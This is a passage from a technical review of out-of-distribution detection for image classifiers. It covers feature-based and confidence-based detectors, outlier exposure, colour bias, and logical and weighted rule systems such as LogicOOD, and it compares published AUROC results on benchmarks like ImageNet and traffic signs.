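In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on the cats, aeroplanes and trucks of CIFAR-10 classified 95% of test images correctly. But the features of dogs, which served as outliers, almost completely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. A network can tell cats from trucks and aeroplanes without encoding anything that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

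To find out how much information the features contain, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both normal images and outliers. They tested it on unused images from the same collections. The oracle has information that no ordinary detector has, so they treat its shortfall from an AUROC of 100% as error that no feature-based detector can avoid. They did this for four networks trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet-OOD, textures and plant photographs from iNaturalist as outliers. On the harder collections, even the oracle couldn't separate the two groups cleanly. (Strictly, this limit applies only to linear boundaries, and a more flexible classifier might do somewhat better.)

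Detectors also fell well short of the oracle, largely because they used directions in feature space that don't help separate the outliers. The group applied principal component analysis to normal images and outliers together and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, it achieved nearly all of the possible improvement.

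An engineer can't choose the best directions without the outliers, because they differ from one collection to another. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but made it significantly worse for textures and for iNaturalist. Two refinements meant to discount unhelpful directions using only normal images helped the transformers little or not at all.

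Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how poorly such choices transfer. They fitted linear detectors to the features of normal images and outliers, then tested them either on new images from a collection used in the fitting or on a collection that the fitting had left out. For comparison, they used a Mahalanobis-type score that needs no outliers at all. These are average AUROCs over 11 networks for ImageNet and six network designs for CIFAR-100:

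| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers used | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| Fitted, tested on a collection used in fitting | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Fitted, tested on a collection left out | 91.7% | 74.7% |

On CIFAR-100, detectors fitted to known outliers were worse at finding unfamiliar ones than a detector that used no outliers. They had mostly learned to recognise particular collections of outliers. An oracle can do the same, so its high AUROC doesn't mean that the features contain a general signal of novelty that a better detector could use.

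A mistake in a benchmark can also produce a gap between an oracle and a detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents that counted memos as outliers although the network had trained on memos. An oracle separated the memos perfectly, while a detector had an AUROC of 32.6% because it correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran retrained the networks without memos, the same detector reached 91.1%. Some gap remained in 19 correctly built tests, where oracles scored 87% to 100% and no detector without access to outliers matched them.

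### Doubt about the label

A classifier can have low confidence on a normal image because the image shows more than one trained class. If a photograph contains a dog beside a pool table, both logits may be high, and each class then gets a probability of about 50%. A detector based on the maximum softmax probability takes this as a sign of an outlier, although the network has recognised both objects.

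Many ImageNet photographs have several correct labels. The New York University group used existing human annotations to find them, and confirmed that networks were much less confident about them than about other normal images. When the group used only these photographs as the normal images, confidence scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Classifiers can also make confident predictions on outliers. In one experiment, a small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks labeled dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it labeled real trucks. For networks trained on ImageNet, confidence scores were no better than chance at distinguishing close-ups of striped textures from normal photographs.

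Because of such failures, these scores miss many outliers. Across 14 networks and three collections of outliers, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, meaning it missed about two in three outliers. The averages for the largest logit, the entropy and the energy were also above 60%. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum softmax probability missed 83.2% of outliers with a ResNet-18 and 56.2% with the largest network.

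Despite these results, confidence is still useful for catching wrong predictions. It was the best score for this in the ImageNet-OOD experiments. An engineer who adopts the proposal by Guérin and colleagues wants to catch wrong predictions, and so would flag the half-hidden stop sign if the network is likely to get it wrong.

### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of example outliers. The training loss has two parts:

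loss = average of CE(f(x), y) over normal images + α · average of CE(f(x′), u) over outliers

Here y is the correct label, α sets the weight of the second part, and CE is the cross-entropy, which penalises predictions that differ from the target. The target u gives every class the same probability, so a ten-class network minimises the loss on an outlier by assigning 10% to each class.

This can improve detection considerably on small images. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the AUROC from 88.0% to 94.8% on outliers resembling CIFAR-10, and from 80.3% to 88.3% on those resembling CIFAR-100. With 200 ImageNet classes as the normal collection, the AUROC rose only 1.5 points on similar outliers and fell from 90.1% to 89.0% on dissimilar ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the method on all 1,000 classes, partly because training outliers that don't overlap with the test outliers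 are hard to find.

Some of the gain on CIFAR may come from recognising which dataset the outliers come from. The benchmark uses different classes for the training and test outliers, but the training outliers and some of the test outliers come from ImageNet. Lee and Kang describe a similar problem, although in their case the detector was fitted to the same collection used for testing.

Outlier exposure lowers accuracy under covariate shift, by more than 10% when the New York University group compared ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers. It also didn't improve the detection of handwritten digits, probably because the training outliers were photographs. A car maker using it would have to weigh better detection of strange objects against more errors on ordinary signs in bad weather.

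An "other" class seems a more direct solution, because it lets the probabilities of the known classes add up to less than 100%, but it works only if its examples represent the outliers that the system will encounter. The group trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", and tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", since these resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

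### Disagreement between networks

Bayesian methods try to separate two kinds of uncertainty about a label. They average the predictions from many plausible settings of a network's weights instead of using one, which is commonly approximated with an ensemble of separately trained networks. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged class probabilities. It is the sum of aleatoric uncertainty, which is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and epistemic uncertainty, which is the remainder due to disagreement among those predictions.

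Suppose two networks each choose between "stop" and "give way". For a badly blurred sign, both assign 50% to each class. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric. For a strange object, one network is certain of "stop" and the other of "give way". Their average prediction is still 50% for each class, so the total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but all of it is now epistemic. A detector that uses only disagreement between the networks flags the strange object and accepts the blurred sign.

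*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects that disagreement between models shrinks as normal training data are added, while outliers remain just as possible. Its experiment with images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks applied a Bayesian method to a linear layer on top of a fixed ResNet-18. Adding training images made detection worse, and its performance approached that of a single network.

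This experiment may exaggerate the problem because a large dataset can determine nearly all the weights of one linear layer. Full networks with different weights can agree on every normal image and still disagree on other images, even when the dataset is large. However, they may not disagree about a particular outlier. If they all rely on the features that separate cats from trucks, they may all confidently call a dog a cat.

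### Larger networks and harder tests

A network trained on more kinds of images is more likely to encode what distinguishes dogs from cats, and the group concedes that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection. The largest network they tested was a version of DINOv2, trained without labels on internet-scale data. Even with this network, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and the best ordinary detector did worse. The features that separate new classes from old ones improved very slowly with scale.

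Pretraining helps networks detect outliers partly because the pretraining data can include similar classes. Among 54 networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD, were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images than others with similar accuracy. They had already trained on such classes, which is an advantage if similar objects appear in deployment but is little evidence that they would detect objects absent from the pretraining data.

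A newer and harder test comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, in which Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for outliers among 2,597 images in ImageNet's own validation set that earlier annotators had been unable to assign to a trained class. Annotators compared each image with similar classes and used reverse image search. They found that 655 images showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a small fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet labels "electric ray". Another 962 did show a trained class, and the annotators couldn't settle the remaining 980.

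Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight networks. The best combination used a method related to the Mahalanobis distance on the features of DINOv3-7B, a successor to DINOv2, and had an FPR95 of 64.4%. With a ResNet-50, the lowest FPR95 was 80.2%. These outliers are unusually difficult because human checkers had already accepted each one as a member of a trained class. They also went through the same collection process as the normal images, so a detector can't succeed by recognising a different source.

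### Where the scores work

On outliers that differ more from the training classes, the same kinds of score do well. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared 12 detectors, including their own, which measures how much an image would add to the diversity of each class's features and also uses the class probabilities. The table gives the average AUROC, followed by FPR95:

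| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.8% / 37.0% | 78.6% / 57.4% | 81.7% / 59.6% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 92.2% / 27.5% | 81.7% / 56.2% | 79.1% / 53.3% |
| Improved Mahalanobis distance | 91.4% / 28.5% | 81.6% / 53.8% | 86.8% / 45.1% |
| Vendi novelty score | 93.1% / 26.9% | 82.3% / 52.6% | 88.5% / 39.0% |

Pasarkar and Dieng chose their detector's settings using random noise images, so the results don't depend on access to realistic outliers. With a ResNet-50, the detector takes 0.78 milliseconds per image, including classification, while the improved Mahalanobis distance takes 64.66.

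The ImageNet averages combine very different results. The Vendi score missed 12.9% of the plant photographs from iNaturalist but 76.1% of SSB-Hard, which contains other ImageNet-21K classes. A detector's rank may also change on new data. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a method called ASH, which removes or rescales some features before computing confidence, reached an AUROC of 95.7% on outliers dissimilar to ImageNet. It reached 75.3% on outliers resembling CIFAR-10, where the maximum softmax probability reached 88.0%.

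### Density in feature space

Features might also rescue density estimation, which fails on pixels partly because local detail dominates the result. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a diffusion model on the features of a ResNet-18 instead of on images. With CIFAR-10 as the normal collection, its density detected house numbers with an AUROC of 93.3%, whereas pixel flows had scored below 11%. The table compares its averages with the highest AUROC among six established detectors:

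| Normal images | Outliers | Density of features | Best established detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 87.3% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dissimilar | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Dissimilar | 79.4% | 82.9% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Similar | 52.2% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Dissimilar | 63.8% | 93.9% |

The density detects outliers almost as well as the leading methods on CIFAR-10 but fails on ImageNet. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or needed longer training for 200 classes. They also tried simpler density models on the same features. For outliers resembling CIFAR-10, a single bell curve had an AUROC of 69.2%, far below the diffusion model. They conclude that better density estimates generally give better detection, but on ImageNet the single bell curve beat the diffusion model.

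The New York University group found the opposite when they varied the quality of one model. They fitted the bell curves used in the Mahalanobis distance to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then moved the covariance matrix step by step towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The curves fitted normal images worse at each step, but the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

The two-feature example shows how this can happen. With the identity matrix, the score is the ordinary squared distance, so image A gets 16 and image B gets 4, the reverse of their Mahalanobis ranking. If real outliers resemble A, the worse-fitting model detects them better. Balachandran likewise explains that dividing by the variance suppresses the signal when outliers differ from normal images mainly in directions that vary a lot. We can't tell from the fit to normal images whether future outliers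 will resemble A or B.

Järve and colleagues prove that, as with pixels, low density is the best possible score if outliers are spread evenly over the feature space. The dogs in the experiment with cats, aeroplanes and trucks violate this assumption because their features are concentrated where the cats' features are.

Even a perfect estimate of feature density would depend on how much detail the features keep. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. Every dog then looks more abnormal than any cat if density is measured over breeds, but dogs and cats get the same density if it is measured over species. Which density is right depends on what the user counts as out-of-distribution, so someone still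 has to decide which differences matter.

### Colour and the Invisible Gorilla Effect

The task a network is trained on can determine which outliers a detector misses, even when a person would see them easily. In the colour bias described earlier, detectors tend to miss foreign marks that differ in colour from the object the network was trained to examine. Anthony and colleagues named this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. On photographs of reddish skin lesions, the AUROC of feature-based detectors was on average 7.1 points lower for marks of other colours than for reddish ones. For confidence-based detectors, the difference was 1.5 points.

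To rule out other differences between the photographs, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the marks digitally, and most detectors again did worse on the dissimilar colours. They also trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on X-rays, and added small squares to the test images as outliers. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 6.3 points lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the hearts in all the images and trained new networks, the AUROC was 4.3 points higher for the dark squares than for the bright ones.

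The missed ink marks lowered the lesion classifier's accuracy, purple by 20 percentage points and black by 9, so a safety system should have caught them.

Anthony and colleagues also tested their explanation, which is that many detectors discount the directions in feature space in which normal images vary most. The directions that responded more strongly to the marks' colour tended to vary more among normal images (a correlation of 0.47). An image can therefore move far in feature space when a mark of an unusual colour is added and still get a low score, as image A did.

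Training with random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation narrowed the gap for some detectors and widened it for others, and strong changes lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 points. Removing the five directions most sensitive to the marks' colour worked better. Anthony and colleagues identified these directions from photographs with colour charts. Removing them also narrowed the gap for ink marks with several feature-based detectors.

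This remedy requires example outliers to identify the colour-sensitive directions, and it suits marks that differ from normal skin in more than colour. A blue stop sign differs from a normal one only in colour, so removing those directions would discard the information needed to detect it.

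## Logical constraints over learned concepts

People can write rules about concepts and use neural networks to detect those concepts in an image. For example, a person writes the rule that stop signs are red octagons, and networks trained on examples classify whether a photograph shows a stop sign, whether it is red and whether it is an octagon. The person doesn't have to define "red" in terms of pixels, because a network learns to recognise it, as specification networks do for concepts in safety proofs. A rule about colour also makes the detector use colour, which many feature-based detectors discount.

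### One image through LogicOOD

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, built such a system, LogicOOD. For the German traffic signs of GTSRB, it has three concept detectors, which are separate networks for a sign's class, colour and shape. They need no extra labelling, because traffic regulations fix the colour and shape of each class. The knowledge base has one rule per class, such as

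class = stop → colour = red and shape = octagon

The arrow means "if … then", so any image that the class detector doesn't call a stop sign satisfies this rule automatically. With invented percentages, a blue stop sign goes through the system like this:

1. The detectors report "stop" (97%), "blue" (94%) and "octagon" (96%). Together these answers form the image's state.
2. A logic program compares the state with the rules and finds that a stop sign has to be red.
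3. Because the state is invalid, the outlier score becomes the threshold τ, which flags the image.

If the state is valid, the score is the negative weighted sum of the three detectors' softmax scores. With equal weights, a red stop sign with confidences of 98%, 95% and 96% gets −(0.98 + 0.95 + 0.96) / 3 = −0.963. The same calculation for the blue sign gives −0.957, so confidence alone would hardly distinguish the two.

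The 43 classes and 40 combinations of colour and shape give 1,720 possible states. The rules allow one combination per class, which leaves 43 valid states.

The rules also help explain an alarm. In one example from Kirchheim and colleagues, the class detector classified an outlier as a "priority road" sign with 100% confidence. Priority road signs are yellow squares, but the colour detector's output was red, so an engineer can see which rule failed. An engineer can also add or change a rule without retraining the networks.

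Kirchheim and colleagues tested LogicOOD on traffic signs, on 33 kinds of fruit with rules like "bananas are yellow", and on PrimateNet, a set of ImageNet photographs of monkeys, apes and lemurs. The ensemble in the table averages the concept detectors' softmax scores without any rules, so comparing it with LogicOOD isolates the effect of the rules. All figures are AUROC:

| Detector | Traffic signs | Fruit | PrimateNet |
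|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 86.1% | 74.6% | 73.9% |
| Ensemble | 99.77% | 98.2% | 95.9% |
| LogicOOD (ensemble with rules) | 99.85% | 98.5% | 92.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.70% | 99.9% | 98.2% |

The rules help slightly on traffic signs and fruit but do harm on PrimateNet.

### Can an extra rule do harm?

Kirchheim and colleagues argue that adding rules to a detector can only improve detection. Suppose the rules exclude only images that the normal source never produces. Rejecting these along with the images the detector already rejects adds only correct alarms, because they are all outliers by definition.

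This argument is valid if the rules are true of every normal image and the system can correctly identify which images break them. LogicOOD, however, rejects an image when the concepts its detectors report break a rule. If a detector mistakes a yellow sign in a normal image for a red one, the reported concepts break a rule and LogicOOD rejects the image.

More detectors make such mistakes more likely. If each detector is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all three detectors in a set of three are correct on 97.0% of normal images, but all eight in a set of eight are correct on only 92.3%. Kirchheim and colleagues prove that, in general, adding a concept never makes it more likely that all the detectors are correct, and adding a rule never enlarges the set of valid states. They conclude that a system may become unusable as it grows, because it rejects nearly everything,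 but won't become unsafe.

That conclusion depends on tolerating the extra alarms. If an engineer requires the system to accept 95% of normal images but the rules already reject 10%, no threshold can meet that requirement. And if too many false alarms lead a driver to switch the system off, the driver loses the correct alarms as well.

PrimateNet is a practical example of the problem. It has 16 classes, and its rules come from WordNet's tree of nouns, such as that every gibbon is a lesser ape, every lesser ape is an ape, and no ape is a monkey. One detector classifies the image into one of the 16 classes, and seven others each detect whether it belongs to a broader category, such as ape. Together they have 16 × 2⁷ = 2,048 possible output states, and 16 of these satisfy the rules.

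The class detector was wrong on 18.6% of all normal images, but on 46.8% of the normal images that the system rejected, so the rules do tend to find mistakes. Guérin and colleagues, who want detectors to catch wrong predictions, would count the rejections of the misclassified images as successes. The other 53.2% of the rejected normal images had the correct class. Each class has only one valid state, so at least one of the seven yes-or-no detectors must have been wrong on each of these images.

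Rejecting a misclassified image can keep a car from acting on the wrong sign. In the GTSRB test, a partly hidden yellow, square sign was misclassified as "keep right", which is a blue circle. The colour and shape detectors correctly identified yellow and square, which conflicted with that class, so the system rejected the image. The AUROC figures treat this rejection as an error.

### The circularity

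To check whether a stop sign is red, the system must detect the sign's colour. The colour detector learned from normal traffic signs, so it is reliable only on images like those. But the purpose of the check was to find out whether the new image is like those.

The method is still useful despite this circularity, because the system can detect an outlier without reading it correctly. If three networks label an image of a carpet "stop", "yellow" and "triangle", all three labels are nonsense, but they contradict one another, so the system flags the image. A colour and shape picked uniformly at random would fit the class only once in 40 tries.

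Real outliers pass more often than that. For a score with only two values, AUROC equals (1 + share of outliers flagged − share of normal images flagged) / 2, so the 86.1% on traffic signs means the rules flagged outliers about 72 percentage points more often than normal signs. If they flagged only a few per cent of normal signs, about a quarter of the outliers had a valid state. One likely reason is that many German signs share a colour and shape. For example, the warning signs are all red-rimmed triangles, so networks that default to common outputs will often produce consistent ones by chance.

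The networks' outputs can also agree because an image misleads all of the networks in the same way. Kirchheim and colleagues show an outlier that looks like a blue roundabout sign. The detectors output "keep left", "blue" and "circle", which is a valid combination. A fourth network, trained to recognise whether an image shows a traffic sign, also classified it as a sign.

The blue stop sign is harder for a different reason. The colour labels come from the classes, so every octagon in the training set is labelled "red". A colour detector could therefore learn to predict "red" from the octagonal shape alone. It would then output "red" for a blue stop sign, and the sign would satisfy the rule. The training images wouldn't reveal the mistake. The outliers in these tests are unrelated pictures, such as textures and scenes, so the results don't show whether this happens.

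Similar problems occur in other systems built on concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy every constraint even if its concepts don't have their intended meanings, because the constraints may allow more than one set of meanings. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a bird classifier that became more confident about several concepts after someone covered the parts of the bird those concepts describe.

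Good labels reduce the problem. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) trained several systems in which one part detects concepts and another uses them to choose a class, then swapped parts between systems. If "red beak" means the same thing in each system, swapping should not reduce accuracy. With labels for 112 attributes of birds, it reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a test with coloured shapes, they gave the concept labels less weight during training. The systems still classified almost perfectly, but accuracy after a swap fell to chance, as did the agreement between reported and true concepts. Even good labels may not separate concepts that always occur together. In their example, wings always appear against a blue background, so a detector might use the background as evidence of wings.

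All of those tests used normal images, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* also tests outliers. It splits a network's features into many separate signals and has a language model describe each one from the training images that activate it most. The language model then judges whether the signals activated by a new image match its content. They matched less often for outliers than for normal images, especially in the later layers. A rule system applied to outliers would therefore often be checking concepts that the image doesn't show.

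Concept detectors are more likely to misread an image in the same way if they share a feature extractor than if they are separate networks, so Kirchheim and Ortmeier expected a drop in performance when their traffic sign detectors shared one. In their test, the AUROC of the strict rules alone fell from 86.2% to 47.7%, and that of the rules with the ensemble fell from 99.9% to 57.0%.

Correlated errors can't be the whole explanation; the detectors probably also became less accurate. With shared features, the ensemble without rules still reached an AUROC of 99.1%. Adding a strict rule lowers AUROC only when the rule rejects a normal image, so a loss of 42 percentage points means the rules rejected at least 42% of the normal signs. If the detectors had only made matching errors, fewer normal signs would have broken a rule.

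One way to weaken the circularity is to check first whether the rules apply at all. Kirchheim and colleagues trained the traffic-sign network mentioned above on example outliers and added the rule "every image shows a traffic sign". The AUROC of the rules alone rose from 86.1% to 99.9%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from a network trained on outliers, as in outlier exposure, though here the class detector needs no retraining. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) turns this first check into a series of yes-or-no checks, from general to specific, for an app that names the architectural style of monuments. Users had sent the app pictures of things that aren't monuments and of buildings in styles it doesn't cover. Each check can use a different detector, and the check an image fails indicates what kind of outlier it is.

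### Giving each rule a weight

Strict rules treat a slight oddity and an impossibility alike. Most people with grey hair aren't young, but some are, and a photograph of one is still a normal photograph. Kirchheim and Ortmeier therefore replace the strict check with a Markov logic network, which gives each rule a weight. The probability of a state z is

P(z) = exp(w₁φ₁(z) + w₂φ₂(z) + … + w_Mφ_M(z)) / Z

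where M is the number of rules, wᵢ is the weight of rule i, and φᵢ(z) is 1 if the state satisfies the rule and 0 if it breaks it. Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible states, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The weights come from normal images. Training looks for the weights that make the states reported for those images as probable as possible. With a single rule, the best weight has an exact formula:

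w = ln(r / (1 − r)) − ln(m / (n − m))

Here r is the share of normal images that satisfy the rule, n is the number of possible states, and m is the number of states that satisfy it. The weight measures how much more often the rule holds for normal images than for states picked at random.

Three of the four combinations of grey hair and youth satisfy the rule "grey hair → not young". If 99% of normal faces satisfy the rule, its weight is ln 99 − ln 3 = 3.5. If 75% do, the weight is zero, because random answers would satisfy the rule just as often. Below 75%, the weight is negative.

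If no normal image breaks a rule, the best weight for that rule is infinite, so the weight it gets depends on when training stops. Kirchheim and Ortmeier start every weight at −1 and train for ten epochs, after which their stop sign rule has a weight of about 4.89. A state that satisfies this rule is therefore e⁴·⁸⁹, or about 133, times as probable as one that differs only in breaking it.

### A score by hand

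Because Z is the same for every image, the outlier score can leave it out:

D_M(x) = −(w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Mφ_M(x))

Breaking rule i raises this score by wᵢ. Kirchheim and Ortmeier then combine it with another detector, such as the Mahalanobis distance. Let p be the share of normal images that score at least as high as x on the other detector. They estimate p by fitting a curve to the scores of normal images. The combined score is D_M(x) · p.

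Suppose a small system has three rules. The stop sign rule has its weight of 4.89, and the rules for "give way" and "no entry" have invented weights of 4.00 and 3.50. An image that satisfies all three gets a score of −(4.89 + 4.00 + 3.50) = −12.39. A stop sign image that breaks the stop sign rule still satisfies the other two automatically, so its score is −7.50.

| Image | Broken rule | D_M | p | Combined score |
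|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red stop sign with ordinary features | None | −12.39 | 0.50 | −6.20 |
| Blue stop sign with ordinary features | Stop | −7.50 | 0.50 | −3.75 |
| Carpet that the detectors read as a red octagonal stop sign | None | −12.39 | 0.01 | −0.12 |

A higher score means an image is more suspicious, so the ranking is right. The carpet satisfies every rule but gets the highest score because its features are rare among normal images.

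But the blue stop sign would probably not be flagged. If an engineer sets the threshold to flag the 5% of rule-abiding signs with the rarest features, it lies at −12.39 × 0.05 = −0.62, far above the blue sign's −3.75. The blue sign would reach it only if its p were 0.083 or less. In this example, breaking the stop sign rule only widens the range of features that trigger an alarm from the rarest 5% to the rarest 8.3%. The multiplication that helps weighted rules accept unusual but normal faces also helps them accept blue stop signs, whereas LogicOOD would flag the same sign outright.

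### Results on signs and faces

Kirchheim and Ortmeier compared strict and weighted rules on traffic signs and on the faces of CelebA, with unrelated scenes, plants, animals and random noise as outliers. The table gives AUROC:

| Detector | Traffic signs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules alone | 86.2% | 51.1% |
| Weighted rules alone | 86.2% | 84.1% |
| Ensemble | 99.80% | 83.4% |
| Ensemble with strict rules | 99.85% | 54.5% |
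| Ensemble with weighted rules | 99.89% | 90.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance with weighted rules | 99.7% | 96.0% |

On traffic signs, weighting the rules makes little difference because they have no real exceptions. The ensemble's FPR95 falls from 0.86% to 0.54% with weighted rules and to 0.48% with strict ones. AUROC rises from 99.80% to 99.89%, which is statistically significant, but the test is so easy that even the plain softmax score reaches 99.0%. Weights do help when the concept detectors share a network, where the ensemble still reached 98.9% with weighted rules but fell to 57.0% with strict ones.

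On faces, strict rules are barely better than guessing, and they make the ensemble much worse. By the same reasoning as before, the loss of 29 percentage points means the rules rejected at least 29% of normal faces. Weighted rules improve every detector that Kirchheim and Ortmeier combined them with. The gain is largest for weak detectors and smallest for the best detector, the Mahalanobis distance.

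The quality of the concept detectors matters too. On traffic signs, weighted rules alone had an AUROC of 81.9% with a small ResNet-18 and 90.3% with a vision transformer. With only a few rules, detection was hardly better than guessing, and it improved steadily as Kirchheim and Ortmeier added more. The stop sign rule helped especially. Only images that the class detector assigns to a class can break that class's rule, so many of the outliers were probably classified as stop signs.

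### Rules that a program found

Nobody publishes regulations for faces, so Kirchheim and Ortmeier let a program look for rules. They chose 14 of CelebA's 40 attributes and generated 702 candidates, mostly of the form "if A, then B", where either part can be negated. Trying every possible set of candidates would take 2⁷⁰² trials, or about 10²¹¹. The program goes through the list once instead:

1. It adds the next candidate to the rules kept so far.
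2. It learns new weights from normal faces.
3. It measures AUROC on a validation set of normal faces and example outliers, which are close-up photographs of textures.
4. It keeps the candidate only if AUROC has risen by more than one percentage point.

The program kept five rules:

- The person is young.
- Heavy makeup → grey hair.
- Lipstick → grey hair.
- Lipstick → no beard.
- Not male → no beard.

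The second and third rules look absurd, but their weights can be negative, so a reader has to check the weights before interpreting the rules. Suppose that 40% of normal faces wear heavy makeup and none of these has grey hair. The other 60% satisfy the rule because they don't wear heavy makeup. If this were the only rule, its weight would be ln(0.6 / 0.4) − ln 3 = −0.69, and a face with heavy makeup and grey hair would get a higher outlier score than one with heavy makeup and brown hair.

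A negative weight on "heavy makeup → grey hair" has the same effect as a positive weight on its negation, "heavy makeup and no grey hair". This differs from "heavy makeup → no grey hair" because every face without heavy makeup also gets the higher outlier score. Rules like this one also help explain why the strict detector does so badly on faces. If it used the same five rules, it rejected nearly everyone wearing makeup and everyone who isn't young.

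Negative weights can also make the combined score misleading. If they outweigh the positive weights of the rules that an image satisfies, D_M becomes positive. Multiplying by p then has the opposite of its intended effect, so rarer features make the image look more normal.

The search selected these rules because they separate faces from textures, so they don't necessarily describe faces well. The rule "the person is young" is false for many normal photographs, but it may still help detect outliers if the network for "young" tends to output "no" for images of carpet. A learned rule that reads like a fact about people can therefore describe how the concept detectors respond to certain outliers.

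This makes the result depend on the example outliers. Kirchheim and Ortmeier repeated the search with each of their other outlier collections and tested the rules on the remaining ones. In most cases, the rules improved on the Mahalanobis distance alone. Rules found with one kind of random noise made detection worse, so realistic examples seem to matter. When the program kept every rule that raised AUROC at all, it ended up with 40 rules that suited the validation images but worked less well on new ones. Requiring a very large improvement from each rule also hurt detection, because too few rules survived.

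Kirchheim and Ortmeier warn that the search can build in discrimination against minorities that are rare in the training data. For example, the rule "not male → no beard" marks women with facial hair as abnormal. The rule about youth affects far more people. If three quarters of the training faces are young and this is the only rule, its weight is ln 3, or 1.1, and every older face gets an outlier score 1.1 higher than a young one. Kirchheim and Ortmeier point out that people can see a written rule and lower its weight by hand, whereas the same bias inside a network's features is hard to notice. But a reader who takes "heavy makeup → grey hair" literally would misjudge what the system does.

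### Learning what a violation looks like

Researchers in 2026 have continued this work mainly as "logical anomaly detection", the task of finding images whose parts are normal but whose combination breaks a rule. *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) still uses rules supplied by people, but trains a network to predict whether an image satisfies them. Normal training images contain few or no violations, however, and a network trained without any can output "satisfied" for every image. This happened in the paper's experiments, giving an AUROC of 50%.

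One way to train on violations of a rule is to build them from the features of normal images. The rule "A → B" is broken only when A is true and B is false, so the method joins the features of one image in which A is true to the features of another in which B is false. The rule determines the correct answer for this pair, so nobody has to find or draw an abnormal picture. After training, both sets of features come from the same image.

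Ascárate and colleagues compared this with a simple calculation that treats concepts as independent. If a detector gives A a probability of 90% and B a probability of 20%, the calculated probability of a violation is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. The calculation works almost perfectly for still scenes with simple attributes, such as "blue sphere", but less well when concepts depend on one another, as with collisions in a video. Training on the mixed features raised the average AUROC from 75.0% to 83.3% on videos of colliding objects, from 82.1% to 89.9% on photographs of everyday objects, and from 49.0% to 72.4% on videos of people and things.

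In these tests, an "anomaly" is any image that breaks the supplied rule, so the figures are meaningful only if the rules make sense. One rule is "land vehicle → bicycle and car". The system detected violations of it with an AUROC of 98.9%, but a photograph of a lorry on an empty road breaks this rule. Ascárate and colleagues warn that rules extracted from data may reflect chance patterns and penalise legitimate but rare cases.

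### Known parts in new combinations

Rules work better for factory inspection than for open roads. The camera stays in place, the parts are known, and many faults are familiar parts in the wrong number, size or order. The concept detectors therefore mostly receive inputs like those they were trained on, which avoids much of the circularity.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SGDB*, use networks to find each part in a picture and measure it. People write the requirements that involve whole numbers, such as how many screws belong in a bag. For lengths and positions, the system learns a permitted range from normal images. If a measurement m should lie between L and U, the penalty is

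max(0, L − m, m − U) / b

where b is a scale that also comes from normal images. In one of their examples, a rope is 1.362 times as long as a reference object, but the upper limit is 1.174, so the picture breaks the constraint by 0.188. This is the kind of constraint that Fariha and colleagues find in tables. Once the networks have turned a picture into named measurements, it has columns like those of the airline flights.

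Ji and colleagues report an AUROC of 98.2% on five types of product from MVTec LOCO, the standard benchmark for such faults. Their system needs training images with labelled parts. A wrong measurement can produce a false alarm or hide a fault, so much of their method checks that each length belongs to the right object and covers all of it.

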